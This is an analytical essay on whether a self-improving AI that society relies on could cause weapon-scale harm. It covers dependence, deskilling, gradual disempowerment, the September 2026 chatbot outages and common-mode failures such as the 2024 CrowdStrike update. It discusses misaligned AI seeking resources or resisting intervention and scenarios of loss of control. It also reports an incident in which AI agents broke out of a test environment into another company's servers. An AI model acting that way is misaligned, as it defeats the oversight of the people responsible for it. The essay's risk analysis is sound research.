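# Could a self-improving AI that society depends on become a weapon? The mechanisms, arguments and evidence

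## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human skill or judgement, such as translating a contract, finding a bug in a program or planning a delivery route. Some writers on catastrophic risk argue that an AI system could become so useful that society cannot do without it, could keep improving itself, and could then do large-scale harm, as a weapon can. Something similar happens with a painkiller when a patient who needed it becomes addicted.

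The argument combines claims from newspaper letters, philosophy papers, magazine essays and company warnings written over more than 160 years. These claims are only loosely connected, so this section separates them before tracing who made each one.

### The six steps

The claim breaks down into six statements:

1. Society depends on the AI. Dependence is how much people lose, and for how long, if the service stops and they must use something else. A village with one shop depends on it heavily. A fallback is whatever can take over (staff, skills, equipment or another supplier), as a paper map does when the phone battery dies.
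2. The AI links many services. If hospitals, banks and power companies all run on one model, a single fault can stop them together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and a blown fuse that darkens every room in a house is a household case. In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next: the power goes, the pumps stop, and the taps run dry.
3. The AI improves itself. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better still. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, explained the recursive part with a family tree in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). To find your ancestors, you ask who your parents are, then ask who their parents are, and keep going.
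4. Something turns it harmful.
5. Nobody stops it in time.
6. The damage is beyond recovery.

A reader can accept any one of these and reject the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar chain for AI catastrophes in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. A hazardous process involving AI has real effects in the world, those effects spread on a large scale, no one intervenes successfully, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. The outcome is permanent only if preservation and recovery also fail. They argue that each link needs its own evidence or theory, because otherwise proof that AI can do serious harm is mistaken for proof that it can end humanity.

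Some simple arithmetic lies behind that rule. If an outcome needs all six steps, its probability is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

If every factor is given an invented figure of 80%, the product is about 26%. But the formula covers only one route. An attacker could use a relied-on system that had never improved itself, in which case the self-improvement factor drops out. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal multiplication of risk factors because it hides such differences between mechanisms. They add that we can infer little about overall risk from blocking one route without examining the alternatives.

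### Two meanings of "weapon", three causes of the shift

In the ordinary sense, a weapon is something a person aims at other people. In a looser sense, it can also be a system that does as much damage as a weapon although nobody aims it. A dam that supplies a valley with water and electricity could become a weapon in either sense. A general could aim it at an enemy town by opening the sluices above it. The dam could also flood the town without anyone attacking, if its wall cracked after years of poor upkeep. The distinction matters for prevention because a treaty or a guard might stop the general, but neither would keep the wall from cracking.

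For AI, the possible causes of the shift are failure without intent, the system's own aims, and human use.

An AI system could fail and cause harm even if neither a person nor the AI intended it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because the system has a flaw. If similar software ran parts of a power grid or a hospital, the same sort of flaw could cause a blackout or a shutdown. Bales also argues that AI could make fewer errors than the people it replaces and still increase the harm from accidents, if its errors bring down a whole interconnected system where a human error would have stopped only one part.

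The system's own aims become a cause through misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Similarly, a call centre that pays staff for every call they close can end up with staff who hang up on difficult callers, though its managers wanted them to be helpful. A misaligned system might also pick up instrumental goals, things it seeks because they help with another aim. The usual candidates are more computing power and continued operation, since both help with almost any task. None of this requires hatred or consciousness. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, whether a system comes to seek resources depends on its objective and constraints, so it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene.

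The remaining cause is human use, where the system may work as its operator intends. An attacker could use it against a target. An owner might not need to attack if the system has become a chokepoint, a part of a network that others cannot avoid, like the only bridge into a town. The owner could then cut off the people who depend on it.

An AI system that people use to cause harm is a weapon in the ordinary sense. A system can also cause harm on the scale of a weapon by failing, without anyone intending or aiming it. A system that chose targets in pursuit of its own goals doesn't fit neatly into either case. It resembles such a failure only in that no person picked the target.

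### Control, and the point of no return

Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system. A lorry driver whose brakes have overheated on a long descent is in a similar position: still at the wheel, still steering, and unable to stop. The word "adequately" carries a good deal of the definition. Sienicki and Sienicki try to sharpen it with a gap between two quantities that change over time:

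G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the capacity of AI systems to do things that have serious consequences. C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them, G, widens. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula helps organise questions but can't yet be used for calculations. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had spare capacity. A gap that stays the same may have been unsafe from the start.

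Losing control permanently is a different category of harm from losing it temporarily. Bales takes his definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This means human extinction, or a permanent collapse or disempowerment. Disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over how their society develops, even if they survive, much as a company founder might keep a good pension but no longer have a vote.

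Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate path to it, in which people transfer important decisions to AI, lose their own agency, and eventually have no realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone does not lead to this outcome, because a society that still has the right to decide, and something to replace the AI with, can take those decisions back.

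### Arguments that begin with "if"

Bales defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. He compares this to NASA engineers asking how a space mission could go badly wrong. The engineers only have to show that a failure is plausible enough to deserve study or a safeguard, not that it will happen.

Nobody knows what the future looks like, so someone building a threat model about it can either argue that certain developments are plausible or assume them and work out what would follow. A model that starts from such assumptions is conditional, like a fire drill. The organisers assume a fire on the second floor and check whether everyone gets out, but nobody takes the drill as a forecast.

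Bales's own model is conditional on assumptions that differ from those behind the six steps. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Under these conditions, harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated wealth make one another worse until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. This requires neither a runaway burst of self-improvement nor an AI that sets out to conquer anything. Someone who worries about AI that redesigns itself within days is assuming a pace of change that Bales's model excludes. Both models may deserve attention, but they describe different futures, and evidence for one set of assumptions can count against the other.

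The six-step claim is conditional in the same way. It describes what could follow if society came to depend on a self-improving AI, and leaves open whether society will.

### From Butler to Joy

The dependence part of the claim is the oldest. Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. In an apparently serious tone, he proposed destroying every machine at once, and argued that anyone who called this impossible was proving that human servitude had already begun. The letter is satirical,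 but Butler's argument still provides a usable test of dependence, which is whether people could give up the technology.

Self-improvement has been part of the argument since the first computers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) described a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

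The better-known version is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often leave out that condition. He opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not warning people against building one.

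Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated this reasoning as separate premises so that a critic could see which one to attack. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that soon afterwards there will be AI above the most intelligent human, and that soon after that there will be AI as far above humans as humans are above mice. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant disasters, a lack of will to continue, or active prevention. His argument, like Good's, concerns how capable the machines become, not whether anybody relies on them for food or electricity.

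The idea of dependence reappeared in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described reading a passage quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then turning the page and finding that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still thought the reasoning in the passage needed an answer.

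Kaczynski imagined machines that do everything better than people, and he considered two cases. In one, people let the machines make more and more decisions because those decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for any human to make well. People then depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide", even though nobody has handed over power and no machine has seized it. In the other case, control stays with a tiny human elite who no longer need everyone else's work and can be ruthless or kind as they choose.

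Together, the two cases cover most of what later writers worry about regarding dependence, shutdown and human use, but neither gives a reason for the machines to do harm. In the drift into dependence, no machine malfunctions or rebels, and Kaczynski declined to guess how machines left to themselves would behave. Joy added that changes to a complex system cascade in ways that are hard to predict, and that a robot that can copy itself poses a different danger from a bomb, which goes off once. He wanted people to give up developing the most dangerous technologies, a narrower version of Butler's remedy.

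### September and October 2026

These ideas reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the alarm to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

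Amodei's warning came close to the connection step of the claim. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Ortutay wrote that this could involve attacks on electrical grids, water, transport and financial institutions. Amodei pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents had done exactly what they were trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax.

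Other commentators focused on different steps. Scribner (2026) wrote in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that self-improvement is not dangerous by itself, and that the fear concerns its combination with rogue agents and a lack of human control. Franzen worried less about AI killing everyone than about some people, a modern version of Kaczynski's elite, using it to oppress and kill others. About a week after Coxon's warning, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh wrote in *Arab News* that a self-improving system with access to financial systems or other critical infrastructure could have severe effects, though he called the scenario speculative. By 30 September, *The Nation* was running Michael Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), with a subtitle about mapping "the pathways to human extinction".

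Zittrain's October interview in the Harvard Gazette comes nearest to the whole claim. The interviewer prefaced one question by saying that current models are generally thought unable to trigger a human catastrophe. Zittrain was concerned about how people are building AI into supply chains, the movement of money, aircraft routing and military deployments, where unforeseen problems could snowball. He thought ways to reverse course might exist even after AI learned to improve itself, but people might decline to use them because cheap superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would offer advances that are hard to give up. He also passed on the sceptics' objection that the argument may assume its conclusion if superintelligence can outwit people "by definition".

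## How societies come to depend on AI

Zittrain worried in the Harvard Gazette that people might keep an AI they could stop, because they would lose too much by giving it up. Two papers from 2025 describe how a society could get into that position through ordinary decisions about money and speed, even if the AI had no aims of its own. One is about firms and armies that adopt AI to keep pace with rivals, and the other is about what happens to people's influence when employers and governments no longer need their work.

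### How reliance builds on itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could make societies depend on AI. Firms that let AI guide their decisions do better, so competitors have to follow or lose business. Once AI-run operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up, so software that began by writing emails goes on to run projects, then departments, then supply chains too large for any person to manage. Managers who stop to check its decisions fall behind. Eventually people's livelihoods depend on automated processes that nobody can easily undo, and people have lost the skills to take over. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would be no match for one that had it.

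Kaczynski described people handing over decisions bit by bit. Hendrycks and colleagues add that competition gives even a reluctant manager a reason to do so. No single step looks like giving up control, since each one saves time or money.

Some arithmetic shows why checking is the first thing to go. Suppose a person needs c minutes to check one decision, and the software makes r decisions an hour. The number of people needed to check everything is

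N = r × c / 60

If a person takes four minutes to check a decision and the software makes 12 an hour, one person can check them all. If a rival's faster service pushes the pace to 60 an hour, checking them all takes four people. The company can hire three more, keep one and check a quarter of the decisions, or buy a second program to check the first. Only hiring preserves the old level of human oversight, but it also raises the wage bill. These figures are invented, but whenever software speeds up and people don't, checking every decision takes more staff time.

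### A control room, from advice to reliance

Operators in an electricity company's control room balance supply and demand from minute to minute and decide which lines to switch off for repairs. Suppose the company buys an AI system to forecast the next day's demand, but the operators still make their own forecast and compare the two. If the AI system stops working, they lose a useful second opinion.

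The forecasts are good, so the company lets the software recommend which power stations to run and which switches to throw. An operator approves each recommendation. After a year of sound advice, the operators approve more quickly and stop making their own forecasts. When two of them retire, the company does not replace them.

Then rooftop solar panels, batteries and electric cars make conditions on the network change faster, so the company lets the software act by itself unless an operator cancels. But an operator with thirty seconds to object to an action based on thousands of readings will usually let it through.

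Finally, the company rebuilds its operations around the software. It runs its lines closer to their limits because the software can react in time, sells the old control desks, and drops manual balancing from the training course. Even at their best, the retired operators could not run this network by hand, because it now depends on reactions faster than a person's. Without the software, the company would have to cut off some customers to reduce the load to a level people could manage.

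In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose limits that would interrupt this slide. They describe four modes of human oversight and match them to different kinds of infrastructure according to the task's complexity, its risk, and the consequences of failure. Under this scheme, the imaginary company might automate its forecasts but still require a person to throw the switches. They also warn that AI designed for uncertainty that can be modeled statistically struggles with cascading failures and with crises outside its training assumptions. The software may therefore perform worst when operators most need to take over.

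In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation in factories and cockpits leaves people to handle emergencies but takes away the routine work that gives them the practice to do so.

There is some direct evidence that AI can have this effect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. But these were experienced doctors, and if the AI was responsible, they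 lost some of their skill within months.

A working fallback can greatly reduce the harm when control systems are compromised. In December 2015 attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the companies restored power within hours by sending staff to operate the substations by hand. They could do this because they still had enough staff and equipment that could be worked manually. The imaginary company would have had no staff to send, and its network could not have been run by hand.

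### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why governments and companies serve ordinary people at all. Part of their answer is that people deliberately control these institutions by voting, suing and choosing what to buy. The rest is that the institutions need people. An employer has to keep its workers willing to turn up, and a state relies on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can strike, emigrate or refuse an order if it treats them badly enough.

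If AI does the work, much of that need disappears. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so household spending has less influence over what companies produce. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to worry about the people who used to pay income tax. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that get their revenue from oil and can neglect their citizens. They expect something similar in culture, where AI could write more of what people read and provide more of their companionship.

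These changes can reinforce one another. A firm that grows rich from automation can use its money to lobby for laws that favour more automation, and those laws make it richer. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks, the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe people coming to need AI more, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions coming to need people less, and both changes can weaken people's bargaining power. A shop worker has some say over her hours if her employer would take a month to replace her. If the employer could replace her overnight, she would have less say, even though her contract is the same and she needs the wage just as much.

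### Objections to both arguments

The competitive argument fits electricity networks poorly, because most are regional monopolies and households can't switch to one with faster software. Pressure to use AI in the control room would have to come from a regulator's cost targets, a shortage of engineers, or a network that has become too fast for people to manage. Competition is fiercer in online retail, but failures there do less harm. Armies are the worrying exception, because they face determined rivals and also handle weapons.

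Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. A sceptic could object that people have depended on electricity for a century and the grid has not taken over anything. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) offer one answer in *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in American infrastructure for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. Engineers can repair power lines after a storm, but if an AI has taken over their work and then fails, society loses both the service and the people who would have restored it.

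AI might also make oversight possible with fewer people, which would ease the staffing problem in the formula. A second program could check the first as quickly as it works, and two programs from different developers may not miss the same errors. But people would then rely on both programs, and someone would still have to know which was right when they disagreed.

A critic of Kulveit and colleagues can point to pensioners, who have stopped working but still vote, own property, and have governments that hesitate to cut their pensions. Usefulness to an employer is evidently not the only source of influence. The likely reply is that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, in states that still need those workers. A country where almost everyone had retired would be different, and there is no example of one to study.

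The comparison with oil states is weaker than it first appears. Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil because its institutions were already strong. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and did not find that reliance on oil and minerals generally made them less democratic. Other political scientists disagree. The dispute at least suggests that a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes won't automatically stop listening to them, and that the laws already in place matter a good deal.

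A harder question for Kulveit and colleagues is why people with capable and trustworthy AI would fail to notice what was happening, since they could ask the AI to warn them, explain the options, and help them agree on rules. The answer depends on whether they can coordinate. Each company might see the danger and still automate, because if it held back alone it would lose to a company that didn't. The argument is much weaker if AI helps people make and enforce agreements. But if AI mostly helps each owner get ahead of the others, the drift continues even when everyone has excellent advice.

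### Wide use and use that nothing can replace

Neither argument can be tested just by counting users. A rough way to write down dependence is as the loss from an interruption that lasts D hours, when the fallback takes T hours to start:

loss = a × T + b × (D − T)

Here a is the hourly loss with no service, and b is the hourly loss once the fallback is running. An office where 500 people draft letters with a chatbot has many users, but its T is a few minutes and its b is small, because the staff can write the letters themselves. The imaginary control room may have only a dozen users, but its a is enormous. A survey of AI use would give the office far more weight because it has more users.

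The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI recently. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to survey data used in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). An older, narrower question, about using AI to produce goods or services, gave 3.7% in September 2023, so joining the two series would exaggerate the growth. Under either question, a firm that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that uses AI to run its warehouse. AI use is spreading, though more than three-quarters of American firms still answer no, and the survey doesn't measure what the firms that use AI would lose without it.

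Pendleton and colleagues come closer to addressing the question of loss. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They contrast a bank whose AI fails and sends a customer an unnecessary fraud alert with an electricity or water company whose AI-enabled controls fail, which may cut off power or water. They also note that AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications, so the dependence is mutual. But the trend they describe doesn't show how dependent a particular system is. A water company could use AI to help schedule repairs or to open the valves, and the values of a and T would be very different in the two cases.

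Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure, which would bring federal help with security. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argues that the industry is already interwoven with public and private services and that other critical sectors depend on it. US law reserves the term for systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. That is a demanding test, and an industry can be interwoven with many services without meeting it. Offices use email for nearly everything, for example, but most can manage without it for a morning.

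Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the leading AI platforms had six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The figures come from Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, which counted a major disruption day whenever user reports about a service exceeded ten times their normal daily volume. It analysed 3.72 million reports that American users made over 471 days to Downdetector, a website for reporting service problems. The reports covered four AI products and two cloud platforms.

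Of those 51 days, Claude had 39, Google's Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two. These add up to the total, so Ookla appears to count each service separately, and two services failing on the same date would count as two days. The definition also makes it risky to compare services. A service that gets many complaints on a quiet day needs many more to reach ten times its normal level, which may be part of the reason ChatGPT had so few days. And because the reports come from users, a service can collect more of them because more people had urgent work to do with it.

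Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, told Broadband Breakfast that AI is becoming a deeper single point of failure than cloud computing alone, because a business takes on the risks of both the cloud company and the AI provider. This is a reasonable warning about reliability, but it is less clearly evidence of dependence, since frequent failures can lead people to maintain a fallback. Households in a village with weekly power cuts, for example, own candles and know where they are. A service that fails once in ten years may leave people much worse off when it does.

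### The outages of 3 September 2026

On a Thursday morning in September, the largest chatbots stopped working for many users at about the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026), written during the outage, reported that outages are common but that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rarely go down together. The outage was as close to an experiment on dependence as anyone is likely to get, because people usually switch to another chatbot when one fails.

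The times below are in Pacific Time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations, the end of Claude's trouble and the times of OpenAI's routing error. The start of Claude's trouble comes from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and the end of OpenAI's incident comes from its *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Both reproduce updates from the companies' status pages. The hours for Grok come from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), and those for Gemini come from *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor. The account of Google's position comes from International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

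| Service | When | What the company confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 6:26 to 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue", with no further detail |
| Grok | about 6:30 to 10:00 | An outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 to 8:17, then more errors; incident closed at 9:55 | A routing error, for the period up to 8:17 |
| Gemini | users reported trouble from about 7:45 to 8:15 | No general outage, only a fault affecting new access keys for developers |

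The confirmed faults at the three American rivals overlapped for at least 34 minutes. Some press accounts differ on details. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15 as the time OpenAI closed its incident, forty minutes earlier than the status page does.

Many people guessed at a shared cause. One obvious possibility was a failure at a cloud or networking company that served all three, but ITPro found that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

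A problem in Memphis is a more plausible shared cause, at least for Claude and Grok, though it is unconfirmed. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre there, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Claude and Grok began having problems within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. When Engadget published its report, Anthropic had not said whether its problem was connected, and the later phrase "infrastructure issue" could refer to a fault in Memphis or in many other places.

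A fault in Memphis would not explain the ChatGPT outage. OpenAI's routing error may have been a coincidence, which is easy to believe given its record of other failures. OpenAI described an earlier failure of about 40 minutes in which a change to its own routing sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. OpenAI (2026) blamed an infrastructure supplier for another failure, on 23 July, which lasted nearly seven hours in all. A network maintenance failure at the supplier caused errors in ChatGPT and other services, and after they had begun to recover, the supplier's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic disrupted them again.

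Outages that coincide are also less surprising when one of the services fails often. Claude had disruptions on 39 days in the first quarter, so a ChatGPT outage on a random day that quarter would have had a 43% chance of falling on the same day as a Claude disruption, though a much smaller chance of falling in the same hour.

ITPro mentions another theory from social media, that people locked out of Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The Downdetector figures give this a little support. According to Gândul, a Romanian news site citing Forbes, American complaints about Grok peaked around 9:45, apparently Eastern Time, soon after it failed. Complaints about Claude peaked only at 10:56, about an hour and a half after its problems began and within minutes of the peaks for ChatGPT and Gemini. This timing would fit people trying one chatbot after another, but it would also fit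 Californians starting work at eight o'clock. OpenAI has not said that extra traffic caused its routing error.

International Business Times reported that the ChatGPT outage drew more than 340,000 complaints worldwide, making it the service's largest by that measure in over a year. The faults affected login, search, image generation and voice conversations. Programmers lost access to Codex and Claude Code. The coding tool Cursor, which runs on other companies' models, also had problems, which its maker blamed on Grok and Claude. According to Pulsetic, Anthropic identified the cause of its fault within 15 minutes but needed over two more hours to deploy a fix.

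The rest of the economy seems to have carried on. Monitor remarked that the world had not stopped, and that people have to write their own code when Claude goes down. The reports from Xinhua, ITPro and Engadget don't mention any power company, hospital or bank that had to halt its work. This is weak evidence, because a hospital that coped with a disruption would be unlikely to issue a statement about it. But a widespread blackout or a failure of card payments would have been hard to miss.

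In terms of the formula, the outages suggest that for most users T was short and b was bearable over three hours. Over three weeks, b might be harder to bear as deadlines passed and customers left. The outages also didn't test the case that most worries Pendleton and colleagues, which is an AI built into a control system. Such an AI may run on the company's own machines, so it need not fail when a public chatbot does.

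The disruption tested the popular safeguard of using several AI models. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised businesses through ITPro to do this, keep fallback procedures and plan for interruptions. A business that had only paid for several models, such as Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, would have found all three faltering at once for half an hour. Using several suppliers protects against simultaneous failure only if they don't share hidden components, and Dai complained that the companies disclose too little for customers to find out. Staff who could do the work without AI were a more dependable fallback that morning.

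### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will usually have time to build such protections. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations slowly change the way they work. A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without speeding up the last one much. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine.

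Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous. They observe that many predictive systems used for high-stakes decisions still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that American hospitals adopted to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add further checks.

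They are also wary of headline figures for AI use. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. But most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The Census figures for 2026 broadly fit this account. A rise of four percentage points in eight months is about six points a year, and at that pace half of American firms wouldn't be using AI until 2031. Adoption seldom follows a straight line, so this isn't a forecast, but the rise is too slow for an economy switching over in a year. The September outages fit too. The work that visibly stopped was office work and programming, where mistakes are usually easy to correct and people had adopted AI quickly.

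Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowed most in critical infrastructure, but *Load-Bearing*, by Pendleton and colleagues, says that adoption there is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as AI, since a grid company might use an old forecasting method that has little in common with ChatGPT. The two papers also differ on regulation, because Narayanan and Kapoor count on regulators to slow dangerous uses, whereas Pendleton and colleagues see a reflex against regulation in the United States and a wish to stay ahead technologically.

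Slow adoption weakens the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues more than that of Kulveit and colleagues. If firms take decades to reorganise, AI can't quickly set a pace that forces everyone else to follow. But the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen over decades. The imaginary control room also changed gradually, as its operators retired one by one and each annual budget looked reasonable.

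Societies may also have time to adapt and not use it. Pendleton and colleagues recall that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet gradually in the 1990s. Some thirty years later, utilities are still struggling with the cyberattacks that those connections made possible, although by Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning the gradual pace should have protected them.

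## How failures spread through connected systems

The connections that utilities began making in the 1990s let attackers in, and they can also spread ordinary faults. If a bad update breaks an AI model that a hospital and a bank both run on, they suffer a common-mode failure. If the model schedules power stations badly and causes a blackout that shuts the hospital, the failure has cascaded.

A second AI model without the same fault would help the hospital after the bad update. It would be useless in the blackout, when the hospital would need a generator.

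### One shared part

Suppose a payment network, an ambulance dispatch system and a water company's control system each fail on 1% of days, for unrelated reasons. The probability that all three fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which works out to about once in 2,700 years.

Now suppose all three rely on one component that fails on one day in a thousand, and their other faults are slightly rarer than before, so that each system still fails on 1% of days. For n systems,

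P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Here c is the probability that the shared component fails, and q is the probability that a system fails through a fault of its own. With c = 0.001, q = 0.009 and n = 3, all three systems fail together on about one day in a thousand, or once in less than three years. Joint failure is now a thousand times more likely, although no system has become less reliable.

Buying more backups hardly helps if they contain the same component. A tenth system makes qⁿ smaller, but the chance that they all fail at once can't fall below c. The danger is also hard to spot in ordinary reliability records. In this example, the shared component slightly lowers the proportion of days with at least one failure, from 2.97% to 2.78%, because some failures now coincide. A regulator who checked each company separately would find no difference.

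Sharing a component can still be the better choice, because a large supplier can afford better engineers than a small water company. If the shared component failed on only one day in a million, all its users would fail together on about two days in a million. Joint failure does more harm when the users normally stand in for one another. Three hospitals in one city lose a great deal by stopping on the same day, because each would normally take the others' patients, while three unrelated offices lose little extra.

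### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attack. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a rule in the update referred to a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. The software read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Many computers restarted, loaded the same update and crashed again.

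CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. David Weston (2024) of Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* that it had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to large organisations that run essential services. Airlines grounded flights, banks and broadcasters lost systems, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully and colleagues, 2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks the researchers could observe.

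Recovery took days because a crashed computer could not download a repair. Technicians had to start machines in a special mode and delete the file, often after typing a long key to unlock the disk. CrowdStrike's chief executive reported that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 25 July.

At Delta Air Lines, the common-mode failure became a cascade. Cancelled flights left crews in the wrong cities, the software that tracked crews couldn't keep up with the changes, and more cancellations followed. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines recovered sooner.

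The damage was limited because not everyone used the same suppliers. Apple and Linux computers didn't receive the faulty file, and neither did Windows computers without CrowdStrike. Manual work also helped, as when some Indian airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. CrowdStrike has since begun sending such updates to a few customers first, so its customers no longer all receive them at the same time.

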